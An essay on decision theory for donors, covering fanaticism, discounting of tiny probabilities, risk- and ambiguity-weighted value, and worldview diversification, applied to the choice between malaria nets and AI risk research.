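One can argue by small steps that a donor needn't mind how small the probability is. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent, which looks like an excellent trade. He then offers a hundred years at 99.9 percent of that probability, and keeps making offers on the same terms.

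| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 6,905 | 10⁶⁹⁰⁵ | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and only slightly lowers the chance of winning it, yet someone who accepts them all dies that night. The argument applies to lives saved as well as years lived. A donor who starts with one life saved for certain can make similar trades until she has only a tiny chance of saving an enormous number.

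The argument by small steps leads to fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worse than a tiny chance of a large enough good, however tiny the chance. More exactly, for every sure value v and every probability p above zero, there is a finite value V such that getting V with probability p is better than getting v for certain. Expected value theory implies this whenever value has no upper limit, because V only has to exceed v/p. But the argument by small steps doesn't involve multiplying values by probabilities, so a donor can't avoid its conclusion just by rejecting expected value theory.

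Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of risky choices has at least one of three unwelcome features.

- **Recklessness:** it accepts the last ticket over the first, and so is fanatical.
- **Timidity:** it turns down some trade in the series, however large the prize and however small the loss of probability.
- **Intransitivity:** it calls each ticket better than the one before without calling the last better than the first.

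They mostly set intransitivity aside. A donor who accepted intransitivity could approve of each trade and still regret the whole series, but she might find that every option available to her is worse than another.

Though timidity sounds like common sense, a timid donor must decide where to stop in a series of exchanges that each seem worth accepting. Suppose she has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives and wouldn't exchange it for a 9.9 percent chance of saving any number, however large. Beckstead and Thomas offer her a different exchange. In 99 percent of the cases where she would have won, she now saves 10,000 people, and in the other 1 percent she saves 999. Surely she should accept. They then keep multiplying the larger number by ten and subtracting one from the smaller. After a thousand exchanges, the smaller number is zero and she holds exactly the kind of gamble she refused.

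One way to be timid is to put a ceiling on total value, so that additional lives count for less and less. But then the value of saving a life depends on how much good the universe already contains. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* revives an old objection to such views, that a donor would have to study ancient Egypt before choosing a charity. If enough Egyptians lived well, total value is closer to the ceiling and her choice may change, even though she can't affect their lives.

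Wilkinson also considers a donor who would take some long shot over saving one life for certain, but no long shot at the same odds over saving 1,000. Multiplying the payoffs in the first choice by 1,000 turns it into the second, so her preference reverses even though the odds and relative payoffs are the same. She could avoid this by refusing such long shots however small the certain benefit. But Wilkinson shows that she must then, at some point, prefer a trivial benefit to an astronomical one that is only imperceptibly less likely.

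Wilkinson doesn't deny that fanaticism feels absurd. In his main example, $2,000 can either buy bed nets that save one life for certain or fund research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has perhaps a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of letting infinitely many happy minds exist in the far future, and a fanatic must choose the research. Wilkinson replies that people's instincts about small chances are poor. In one study, many respondents thought that an operation with a 1 percent risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. That is a good reason to distrust the instinct against fanaticism, but people who can't feel the difference between zero and 1 percent may also be wrong when they feel that a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance is worth considering.

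Recklessness also has strange results. One example is a gamble with a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. But whatever the gambler wins will be finite, so she will wish she could exchange it for another try. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories generally imply that some gambles are better than every prize they could yield, unless the theories reject an even more obvious principle. They also show that a reckless person who thinks infinite value is possible must prefer any chance of it, however small, to any finite good.

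This last result is awkward for anyone who uses fanaticism to defend gifts to AI risk research. Those gifts looked better than nets because preventing extinction might save a vast number of people, but a consistent fanatic would disregard that estimate and fund whichever project had the better chance of infinite value. That could be AI research, if controlling AI is the best route to infinite value, or it could be positronium.

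### Rounding small chances down to zero

In a letter of 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton defends the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that people who always maximise expected utility will very probably end up poor or dead for nothing, and that they should ignore very small probabilities whatever the payoff. One of his reasons, as Wilkinson describes it, is that we only live once. A gambler with endless turns will eventually win at long odds, but a person gets too few turns for the average to matter much.

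Wilkinson grants that this may be right for choices about one's own life. He thinks it is weaker in ethics, because so many people make choices that affect the world that some of their long shots will succeed. That reasoning works for independent gambles, such as thousands of donors who each back a different vaccine. But the outcomes of gifts to AI risk research depend on one another, because they all concern the same event. On the example's assumptions, a million gifts of $1,000 together have only a one-in-1,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. Even as a group, the donors should expect to change nothing, so Monton's worry applies to the group as well as to each member.

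A rule for ignoring small chances needs a cutoff, and any cutoff gives odd results close to it. Suppose the rule ignores chances below one in a million. In the running example, a gift of $1 million has exactly a one-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe, so a donor with $1 million may count eight billion lives, while one with $990,000 must count none. According to Beckstead and Thomas, even a chance to create 10⁸⁰ lives, if it is just below the cutoff, is worth no more than a very slightly better chance to create one. The rule doesn't eliminate long shots either, because a donor must still give up any sure good for a large enough prize whose probability is just above the cutoff.

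The result of ignoring tiny probabilities also depends on how the donor describes the possible outcomes. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that every rule of this kind has this fault. A $1,000 gift for nets has about an 18 percent chance of saving a life. But if the charity protects a million children, the chance that the gift saves any particular child is about one in 5.5 million. A donor who listed the children separately and ignored any chance below one in a million would conclude that nets do no good.

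Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ranking the possible results from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends of the list, except to break ties. The donor then treats "some child lives" as one result, as she should. But Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule, including this one, leads to either fanatical verdicts or circular preferences.

Another approach is to keep the tiny probabilities but plan for mistakes about them. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues Bostrom's dialogue with a friend who gives Pascal this advice. Suppose half of all muggers have a one-in-10¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a one-in-10²⁰ chance. If Pascal can't tell them apart, the real chance is about one in 2 × 10¹⁶, whatever he guesses. If he guesses the higher figure, he should halve it, and he can then refuse a mugger who offers an expected return of only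 50 percent. If he guesses the lower figure, he should multiply it by 5,000 and be keener to pay the man who looks less honest. Pascal finds this bizarre. In Russell's models the correction is always finite, so a large enough promise would still persuade Pascal to hand over his wallet. Karnofsky's adjustment avoids that only because it assumes that doubt grows as fast as the size of the claim.

Russell's characters also imagine donors who must choose between nets and "magical machines". Nobody is exploiting these donors, but they may well overestimate a small chance despite doing their best to estimate it. A commenter called Richard, under *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, thought the real difference between good and bad long shots was how well founded the probability is. If astronomers could show from long observation that a telescope had a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing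 extinction, he would take the figure at face value. He distrusts probabilities that people have more or less made up, because they could easily be wrong by many factors of ten. Karnofsky had told Beckstead much the same in 2010. On this view, the donor's one-in-a-billion figure is doubtful because it rests on a guess about what a billion dollars would achieve, and a larger gift based on the same guess would be no better founded.

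### When a million donors ignore their share

Suppose a million people are each deciding whether to give $1,000 to AI risk research. Each gift has a one-in-a-billion chance of averting the catastrophe, so if all of them ignore chances that small, nobody gives. Together they have turned down a one-in-1,000 chance of saving everyone, worth eight million lives in expectation. Wiblin found it peculiar that a cutoff could rule out a project for each person deciding alone but allow it for a hundred people considering it together.

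A supporter of the cutoff can reply that each donor should judge the policy of the whole group. But a donor's gift is part of a reasonable bet if she counts everyone who might give, and not if she counts only herself, and the rule gives her no way to choose between the two. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests counting a risk as ordinary if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of grouping the acts. Voting, road safety and most gifts to AI research would then count as ordinary, although someone still has to decide which groupings are reasonable.

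A donation can also differ from a mugging in what happens when many people give. If a million people hand their wallets to Pascal's mugger, he is still almost certainly lying, and the chance that anyone benefits barely changes. A million gifts to research pay for many more researchers and experiments than one gift does. But the extra work helps only if research brings benefits by degrees, or if the total comes near what success requires, as in Dickens's model of a gift that tips the balance. If the whole approach is hopeless, a million gifts do barely more good than one, as with the mugger.

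Adding up the gifts gives her a reason not to dismiss her share merely because it is small, but it doesn't oblige her to give. She decides only about her own $1,000, and her choice doesn't affect whether other people give. Whether her share is worth $1,000 depends on what the other 999,999 gifts would achieve and on what else she could do with the money.

### How large the payoff would be

Yudkowsky has long denied that his case for AI research is a Pascal's mugging. In a 2013 exchange with Karnofsky on LessWrong, he said that he had coined the term for what he thought was a fallacy, and that people who work on existential risk should not argue from low probabilities of large impacts. His first reason was that some ways to reduce the risk have at least a medium probability of working, and donors should fund these instead of any long shot. His second was that saying a probability can be as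 small as you like is bad reasoning, because then no fact about the world could change your mind. He has since regretted inventing the phrase, which people now apply to any appeal with high stakes, however likely the danger.

His denial concerns the danger and what the field could do about it. If he is right, a single donor's chance of making the difference is still just as small, but she is contributing to something that might plausibly succeed. In the same discussion, a commenter said that any reasonable person who heard Salamon's figure of eight lives per dollar would group it with Pascal's mugging. Karnofsky repeated that a vast possible payoff isn't enough to recommend a charity. He also suspected that people who stress vast payoffs forget that ordinary good works can have them too. A child saved by a bed net may help others, who help others in turn, with some small chance of an enormous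 effect.

Donors who count future generations are often betting at much longer odds than they realise, because the payoff is uncertain too. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, a $1,000 gift has a one-in-100-billion chance of averting a catastrophe. Their second estimate of the future's size is based on a one-in-a-billion chance that people settle the solar system, so a donor who relies on it is betting that both will happen.

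1/10¹¹ × 1/10⁹ = 1/10²⁰

Pascal thought his mugger was 10,000 times more likely to deliver. Greaves and MacAskill call the rejection of fanaticism one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail, though they suspect the drawbacks of the alternatives are too great.

The philosopher David Thorstad attacks the size of the payoff instead. People who think that extinction is likely this century, he argues, should ask why later centuries would be safer. Suppose that each century of human life is worth v, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Survival to the end of this century is then worth v/r, because humanity can expect to last about 1/r centuries more. If a programme removes a fraction f of this century's risk and does nothing about later ones, its value is

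f × r × v/r = f × v.

Removing all of the risk for one century is worth only one century of human life, however high the risk is. A greater danger makes this century's work more urgent, but it also shortens the future that the work would save, and these two effects cancel out.

If each century has ten billion people and $1 billion removes a hundredth of this century's risk, the programme saves 100 million lives in expectation, or ten per $100. In Greaves and MacAskill's largest future, the figure was a trillion per $100. Thorstad's argument therefore removes nearly all of the astronomical payoff, but saving a life still costs only $10, far less than with nets. The two would cost the same per life if $1 billion removed only about 1/55,000 of the century's risk, and a donor has little evidence about whether that figure or a hundredth is closer to the truth.

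Longtermists answer that this may be an unusually dangerous period, and that the risk will fall permanently once humanity has learned to control AI. Thorstad considers the arguments for this inconclusive. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies that they needn't be conclusive, because even a 1 percent chance of a very long and safe future makes the expected stakes immense. One percent is not a Pascalian probability, but the donor has to multiply it by her chance of averting the catastrophe. In the running example that chance is one in a billion, so the combined probability is one in 100 billion.

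A donor can avoid the longer odds by counting only people alive today. Thorstad's calculation then makes no difference to her, because the estimate of $125 per life never included future people. She still faces odds of one in a billion, but the possible benefit is eight billion lives saved, which is large but not astronomical.

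## Whether a donor may prefer the safer gift

In 2011 a reader asked John Baez, a mathematician and climate activist, what he would do with $100,000 if he had to give it to charity. Baez chose Médecins Sans Frontières (Doctors Without Borders), because he was risk-averse and it seemed to achieve its goals. He granted that a gift to an organization like the Singularity Institute could have a lower chance of doing good and still be worth more on average, but he would need time to find a risky option he trusted. He also thought that averages matter most to someone who repeatedly makes the same small bet, and that people should be more careful with large bets they can't repeat, because "you only live once".

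The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the novelist Greg Egan also thought Médecins Sans Frontières a good choice, according to a comment under *John Baez interviews with Eliezer parts 2 and 3*. In notes from a March 2012 conversation, GiveWell (2012) recorded Baez's belief that AI safety would be important in the future. If he had $1,000 to give soon, though, he would still look at Médecins Sans Frontières and GiveWell's own recommendations.

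Some LessWrong users replied that Baez had misunderstood expected utility, because a person's aversion to risk belongs in the utility function. If someone's utility is the square root of her money, $10,000 gives her 100 units, while an even chance of $30,000 gives her about 87 on average. She therefore maximises expected utility by refusing the gamble, even though it pays $15,000 on average.

Playing safe makes sense with a donor's own money because each extra dollar does less for her than the last. The lives she saves don't lose value in this way, so if she counts every life equally, she needs another reason to prefer the safer gift.

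### Giving bad outcomes more weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak offers one. In her theory, which Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, applies to donors, a person can value every life equally and still care more about what happens if things go badly. Rank the possible outcomes of a gift from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ, and let pᵢ be the probability of getting at least xᵢ. The gift's risk-weighted value is

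x₁ + r(p₂)(x₂ − x₁) + … + r(pₙ)(xₙ − xₙ₋₁).

The donor is sure of at least the worst outcome, so she counts it in full. She then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of its probability. If r(p) = p, the result is the ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², she is risk-averse, and a 50 percent chance of an improvement counts as only 25 percent.

Suppose one charity does 1 unit of good for certain, and another has a 1.1 percent chance of doing 100 units. The second has the higher expected value, 1.1 units. But with a risk weighting of r(p) = p², it is worth only 0.011² × 100, or about 0.012 units, so a donor this risk-averse chooses the first.

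That reasoning, which seems to prove Baez right, treats the gift's effect as the only uncertainty. Suppose instead that humanity has a 0.9 probability of avoiding a catastrophe, and that the world will be worth 100 units if it does and nothing if it doesn't. One gift raises that probability to 0.901. Another saves lives in poor countries, which adds 0.111 units, but only if there is no catastrophe, since otherwise those people die too.

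| Gift | Gain in expected value | Gain with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a catastrophe less likely | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Saves lives in a world that survives | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The risk-averse donor now values preventing the catastrophe twice as highly as saving lives directly, although the expected gains are equal. With this r, the ratio is the same whatever humanity's chance of survival. But the ratio changes if the people she saves would live most of their lives before any catastrophe. Saving them is then a gain of 0.1 units whether or not the catastrophe happens, so it counts in full, and she would prefer it if she thought humanity's chance of survival was below one half. Risk aversion could therefore lead her to choose nets only if she were very pessimistic.

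Buchak compares three programmes. Existential insurance, such as a campaign against nuclear weapons, makes a terrible outcome less likely. An existential lottery ticket, such as a plan to settle Mars, makes a wonderful outcome more likely. A steady programme, such as bed nets, almost certainly does a small amount of good. She values the terrible outcome at −100, an ordinary one at 0 and the wonderful one at 100. The table adds an illustrative 5 percent probability for each extreme. Each programme has an expected gain of 1.

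| Programme | Gain with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|
| Insurance: terrible outcome 1 percentage point less likely | 1.91 |
| Steady: about 1.1 units more in the ordinary outcome | 1.00 |
| Lottery ticket: wonderful outcome 1 percentage point more likely | 0.11 |

A donation to AI risk research may resemble insurance or a lottery ticket, depending on what the donor hopes it will achieve. Giving to stop AI from killing everyone is like buying insurance. Rain supported the Singularity Institute in the hope of something that would end death and pain, which was at least partly like buying a lottery ticket. Risk aversion favours the first donor's gift over bed nets but counts against Rain's, even if both give to the same group.

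### When the odds themselves are unknown

Baez might instead have worried that nobody could say what the Institute's chances were. Many people dislike ambiguity, which is uncertainty where one cannot put a single probability on an outcome. They would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, whichever colour wins.

Buchak represents this with a rule called α-maximin. The donor works out a gift's expected value under every probability she considers reasonable. She then gives the highest result a weight of α and the lowest a weight of 1 − α. If α is below one half, she is ambiguity-averse.

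Suppose a donor can't decide between two of the earlier guesses, that $1 billion of research removes a hundredth of the risk from AI or that it removes only a ten-thousandth. Her $1,000 then saves either 8 or 0.08 lives in expectation, compared with 0.18 for nets. Under Buchak's rule the research is worth 0.08 + 7.92α lives, which is more than the figure for nets if α is above about 0.013. She would therefore choose nets only if she gave the more optimistic guess almost no weight.

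Her dislike of ambiguity matters much more if she takes seriously the chance that safety research might backfire. If she thinks it reasonable that her $1,000 would cause eight deaths in expectation, the range runs from −8 to 8 lives saved and the research is worth 16α − 8. That is below zero for every ambiguity-averse donor, so she should choose nets.

Buchak concludes that, among programmes with equal expected value, risk-averse donors prefer insurance to the steady programme and risk-seeking donors prefer the lottery ticket. Only donors who are averse to ambiguity rank the steady programme first, and even they may prefer insurance if they are risk-averse enough. In Buchak's framework, donors who prefer nets can defend their choice better by saying that they know roughly what nets achieve than by appealing to caution about risk, the reason they often give.

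### Splitting the gift

A risk-averse donor may also have a reason to split her money, contrary to the standard argument for giving everything to the best charity. Buchak imagines a donor with $200 and two charities. Each $100 does either 1 or 2 units of good, depending on whether the charity that receives it is effective. If each charity has an even chance of being effective, every way of dividing the money has an expected value of 3. With r(p) = p², the risk-weighted values differ.

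| Relation between the charities | All to one | Half to each |
|---|---|---|
| Both are effective or neither is | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Independent | 2.5 | 2.63 |
| Exactly one is effective | 2.5 | 3 |

Splitting helps most when one charity succeeds exactly where the other fails. Buchak's examples include two medical research programmes that rely on rival theories of what causes a disease. Splitting can reduce ambiguity in much the same way. Suppose the donor doesn't know whether the first charity's chance of being effective is 25 or 75 percent, but knows that the second's is 75 percent if the first's is 25, and vice versa. Either charity alone offers an expected value between 2.5 and 3.5, while splitting gives exactly 3.

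These results assume that nothing else in the world is uncertain. Buchak describes three cases where a risk-averse donor shouldn't split her gift. If one charity protects against a danger the world already faces, she should give it everything. If everyone else gives to one charity, she should give everything to the other, to balance the total. And if the value of the world is already uncertain enough, her gift barely affects the overall risk, so she should choose the charity with the higher expected value. A donor who worries about AI and has $1,000 may well be in the first or third case.

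Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, objects to any risk aversion in charity. He thinks people may be cautious on their own behalf but should maximise expected welfare when the outcome affects others. This view is appealing when, for example, ten children are in danger and a rescuer can either save one, chosen by lot, or take a 20 percent chance of saving all ten. If the rescuer is risk-averse and weights probabilities by r(p) = p², the gamble is worth only 0.4 lives, so the rescuer saves one child. But each child has a 10 percent chance of survival if one is chosen by lot and a 20 percent chance under the gamble, so all ten would ask the rescuer to gamble, however cautious they are.

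Nets and AI risk research help different people, so a donor can't settle the choice between them by asking what everyone affected would want. Buchak leaves open whether the donor should use her own attitude to risk, that of the people she hopes to help, or some objective standard. Buchak expects many answers to favour caution, because most people are cautious. But she notes that many people are also drawn to small chances of large prizes, and that attitude would favour the existential lottery.

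Snowden accepts that donors may have other reasons to support several charities. For example, one charity might diagnose a disease that another treats, so each makes the other's work more valuable.

### Caution about the world or about one's own part in it

A donor who turns down AI risk research because her money will almost certainly achieve nothing is reluctant to gamble with the amount of good she does herself. This attitude, known as difference-making risk aversion, is a concern about her own impact rather than about how the world will turn out. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that it is not pure benevolence, which they define as preferring one option to another exactly when it is better for the world.

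Two hypothetical donors, each with $1,000 to give, prefer the safer gift. Mustafa thinks a bed net charity is slightly better than a deworming charity, but believes that each has a 50 percent chance of doing no net good in the long run. He splits his money between them to reduce the chance of achieving nothing to perhaps 25 percent. Evie is convinced that preventing extinction has far more expected value than anything else. She still chooses a health charity, because $1,000 spent on preventing extinction has perhaps a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of succeeding.

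The case against them starts with a coin toss that Greaves and colleagues call "Swap and sweeten". If the donor does nothing, the world will be worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. She can instead choose A or B, where x is some positive amount.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| World if she chooses A | 20 | 10 |
| World if she chooses B | 10 | 20 + x |
| What A adds to doing nothing | 10 | 10 |
| What B adds to doing nothing | 0 | 20 + x |

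The first two rows show that B is better for the world. Under either option, the world has an even chance of being worth 10. Otherwise it is worth 20 under A and more under B. B therefore stochastically dominates A, meaning that it is at least as likely to reach any level of value and more likely to reach some. But the last two rows show a donor that A certainly adds 10, while B might add nothing.

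If the donor's satisfaction is the square root of what she adds, A is worth √10 to her and B is worth ½√(20 + x), so she chooses A whenever x is below 20. The working paper gives this threshold as 2.5. When x is 10, she chooses an even chance of a world worth 10 or 20 over an even chance of a world worth 10 or 30.

She could reply that on heads, A leaves the world better off than B would. That is true, but on tails B is better by more. To prefer A, she must care more about helping on heads than on tails, and the only difference is that if she chose B and the coin landed heads, she would have given little or no help.

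The other argument concerns donors who act at the same time. Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does harm equal to losing x lives, or a risky one, which saves either nobody or four people. The two risky projects depend on opposite events, so exactly one will succeed. If both men choose their risky projects, they save four people for certain. If both choose their safe projects, the net result is 4 − 2x lives saved, which the working paper misprints as 44 − 2x.

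If each man's satisfaction is the square root of the lives he saves, the risky project is worth ½√4, or 1, to him, and the safe one is worth √(2 − x), which is higher whenever x is below 1. If x is 0.5, both choose the safe one to protect their own records, and together they achieve the equivalent of three lives saved instead of four.

Aversion to ambiguity can have the same result. Bussaba and Rochana each bet on a ball from one of the two urns described earlier. One wins if the ball is black and the other if it is red. A winning bet saves 10 lives with the known urn and 10.5 with the unknown one. If both choose the unknown urn, exactly one of them wins and they save 10.5 lives for certain. But each is averse to ambiguity in her own result, so both choose the known urn and they save 10 lives.

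Purely benevolent people can fail too. For example, two friends who only want to have lunch together may go to different restaurants because each guessed wrong about the other. Greaves and colleagues reply that the friends failed because of mistaken beliefs, whereas Rio and Renzo had no false beliefs and failed only because of what they wanted. They show that people who share the same beliefs and maximise the same expected value always have an option that none of them would want to depart from and that isn't certain to be worse than another.

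They concede that two people who care only about the world can also choose badly together if one is more risk-averse than the other. They suggest that this is either a defect in at least one person's benevolence or a failure of coordination, like the friends' lunch.

Rio and Renzo's situation is unusual because their risks cancel out, whereas gifts to AI risk research mostly concern the same event. The example fits better if donors back rival approaches to alignment and one of those approaches is certain to work. "Swap and sweeten" needs no such assumption, so it is the more serious problem for Evie.

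### What counts as doing nothing

In *Better difference-making views*, St Jules (2024) sympathises with donors who want to avoid wasting their efforts, but has further objections. To measure the difference she makes, a donor has to compare each option with some default, usually doing nothing. St Jules thinks someone who judges acts only by their consequences has no reason to give inaction this special role.

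Aversion to risk in her own impact could also stop her from acting at all, because almost any act has unpredictable effects on the distant future. Suppose a fair coin is flipped. If she does nothing, a tornado strikes on heads, and if she donates, one strikes on tails. The chance of a tornado is the same either way, but compared with doing nothing, her donation might prevent a tornado or cause one. She gives the possible harm more weight than the possible benefit, so she keeps her money. This applies to bed nets as well as AI risk research, so an attitude that was supposed to favour nets may end up being a reason not to give at all.

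St Jules suggests several repairs. A donor could give less weight to very large effects in both directions, which would still tend to favour nets over long shots. Or she could treat each option as the default in turn. Suppose she is choosing between saving one life for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million. If the sure thing is the default, switching to the gamble will probably save one fewer life. But there is also a tiny chance that switching from the gamble to the sure thing would save 999,999 fewer lives, which someone very averse to large losses can't easily ignore. On some versions of this approach, she would favour the gamble more strongly than a donor who simply calculated expected value.

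### The wish for a meaningful life

Greaves and colleagues suspect that many cautious donors want their own lives to mean something. A woman who has bought malaria nets for years can tell herself that some children are alive because of her. If she had funded work to prevent human extinction, she would most likely have to conclude that her sacrifices changed nothing. This explains why she is cautious about how much difference she makes herself, rather than about how well the world goes.

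They doubt that it justifies the donor's preference. In one of their examples, Jacinta and Abdullah see a drowning child, and only one of them can attempt a rescue. Abdullah would do it better, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the rescuer. In another, Jon hears of a landslide and hopes it is severe, because he could then save six people instead of two, even though 14 others would die instead of one. Jacinta and Jon may each get a more meaningful story to tell, but surely neither is motivated by concern for the victims.

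If a donor thinks being benevolent would give her life meaning, it makes little sense for her to seek that meaning through a preference that makes her less benevolent. Greaves and colleagues call this a "semi-egoistic halfway house". The objection applies to someone like Evie, who thinks she is trying to do the most good, but not to a donor who, like Tomasik, openly wants some visible achievement for herself. Greaves and colleagues don't claim that every departure from benevolence is wrong. But a donor like Tomasik can satisfy her wish with a small part of her budget, so the wish hardly justifies giving her whole budget to nets.

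### If survival could be worse than extinction

The case for existential insurance assumed that extinction is the worst that can happen. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) considers what follows if a risk-averse donor thinks a long future full of misery would be worse. Pettigrew measures value in years of extremely happy human life and uses Buchak's theory with the risk function r(p) = p¹·⁵, which is less cautious than p². Someone with this attitude would accept about 35 units for certain instead of an even chance of 100.

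| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion very happy years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or short and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
| A billion miserable years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

When the futures are weighted by probability alone, the very happy one counts a hundred times as much as the miserable one. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 makes the other three futures proportionally more likely, which adds about a billion units of expected value. But after the adjustment for risk, the miserable future counts nearly five times as much as the very happy one. Making humanity's survival more likely then makes things worse, and under the theory, a charity that brings about a peaceful end to humanity ranks above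 one that prevents extinction.

Pettigrew does not ask anyone to act on this conclusion. He thinks many people will take it to refute one of the assumptions behind it, and he stays agnostic about which one. But he argues that it would apply even to donors who aren't risk-averse themselves. In his example, a leader must decide for eight hikers roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain. Five would accept the risk of serious injury to reach the summit and three would not. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because people whose choices could harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Since most people are risk-averse, he concludes that donors who affect the whole future should be cautious on everyone's behalf.

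A utilitarian can reply that she has no more reason to adopt other people's attitudes to risk than their moral views. The hikers also had a safe way down, whereas extinction is itself a terrible harm to the people it kills. Many of the cautious people whom Pettigrew wants donors to respect would presumably be horrified if their caution were treated as a reason to end the world.

Risk-weighted value is attractive because it fits how ordinary cautious people choose, but hardly any of them would give up humanity's future to avoid a one-in-10-million chance of misery. That also counts against the theory. A defender can reply that expected value fits their choices no better, since it implies that we should let a million people die today for a tiny increase in the chance of a billion happy years.

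Pettigrew's result holds for a wide range of extinction risks, but it depends on the chance of the miserable future. With his other figures unchanged, the recommendation reverses if that chance is below about one in 24 million. For a donor who uses p², the threshold is about one in 100 million. Nobody can tell whether one in 10 million or one in a billion is closer to the truth. The result also reverses for a donor who uses p¹·⁵ if art, science and other achievements make the very happy future more than 2.5 times as valuable as its pleasures alone would.

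A donor can also fund work that makes the future better as well as longer. In Pettigrew's model, a small improvement is enough to restore the case for preserving humanity at p¹·⁵, though more cautious donors need a larger one. The miserable future he describes includes people enslaved by a small oligarchy. An AI that reliably does what its owners want could help such an oligarchy, so a donor who fears this might prefer policy research on who controls AI to technical work on making it obedient.

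None of this affects a donor who counts only people alive today and considers the death of them all the worst outcome. Risk aversion still gives her a reason to prevent a catastrophe.

### Funders who divide their money between worldviews

Coefficient Giving splits its money on a far larger scale, but not mainly because it dislikes risk. In July 2026, it raised its planned 2026 funding for GiveWell's recommended programmes from $175 million to $1 billion, according to its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). GiveWell had committed $418 million in grants in all of 2025, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Coefficient also expects to spend more than $1 billion on AI risk research and related work in 2026, so it is funding both of the options that Baez faced.

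The policy behind this is worldview diversification. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes four sets of moral and practical assumptions, which focus on global health, catastrophic risks, scientific progress and animals. Coefficient splits its giving among them mainly because they may have no common scale. For example, work against factory farming may look far better than health programmes if animal suffering matters even a little, but worthless if it doesn't, and more evidence about farms wouldn't settle whether it matters.

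Coefficient is also large enough to exhaust the best opportunities in a field, which gives it a reason to divide its money between causes that someone who maximises expected value could accept. If the value of another dollar is inversely proportional to what a cause has already received, and AI risk research is three times as good as global health at equal funding, the best division is three to one in favour of AI risk research. Even if the grantmaker were certain of the threefold advantage, it would do less good by giving everything to AI.

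Coefficient Giving had more specific reasons for giving GiveWell so much more in 2026. It expects far more money for global health in future, partly from assets whose value could still collapse, and wants to save lives before the cheapest opportunities are gone. GiveWell can also spend large sums with little work from Coefficient's staff. And if transformative AI arrives safely, it could make the world so rich that people need much less aid later, which is a reason to spend health money sooner. Coefficient's leaders disagree about how much diversification influenced the decision. One sees GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants as a modest extra form of diversification, while the other thinks the cost-effectiveness comparison already accounts for the grants' advantages.

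Dalva, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the grant a bad decision because he expected donations to AI, biosecurity and several other fields to do much more good over ten years. If the next dollar would do more good in those fields, diminishing returns can't justify the grant. Coefficient could still defend the grant by saying no single measure of good applies to all of these fields. It acknowledges that giving on that basis won't do the most good by any one standard.

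Coefficient Giving thinks smaller donors can reasonably concentrate on one area. That follows if the reason for splitting donations between areas is diminishing returns. But the argument that worldviews have no common scale doesn't depend on budget size. A donor who finds the case for bed nets and the case for AI risk research equally credible, and sees no way to compare them, has the same reason to split $1,000 as Coefficient has to split $2 billion.

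## Which reasons a donor can offer to other people

A woman who splits $1,000 between bed nets and AI risk research because she can't compare them has to satisfy only herself. If she tells a friend to do the same, asks him for money on behalf of a charity, or spends money he has already donated, he can fairly expect more justification from her.

### Explaining, recommending, asking and spending

Cotra's account of her gift to the campaign for farm animals mainly explained why she gave. She said the gift was very unlikely to be the best use of the money, so she could hardly have misled anyone about that. But *Giving from the heart* also refers readers to other writers for advice on how to help. One of them had claimed that donations to the campaign did many times more good than the next best way to help animals. Cotra added a footnote saying that the advantage was much smaller by the time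 she gave. The claim needed correcting because readers might give money because of it, even though it had nothing to do with why she cried.

"It fascinates me" fully explains why a donor gave. It is useful advice to people who share her taste or have grounds to believe that her interest is a guide to good projects, as Ngo thinks his is. Anyone else needs information they can check, such as what the group has published, what it would do with another $1,000, and whether other funders have turned it down.

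A donor can also recommend a gift for reasons that didn't move her. A surgeon who loves operating may truthfully tell a patient that surgery is the best treatment. The patient would still want to know that the surgeon loves operating, because someone who wants to operate may not have looked hard at the alternatives. Similarly, a donor who gave out of fear can honestly give a friend the estimate of $125 per life, but she should mention the fear.

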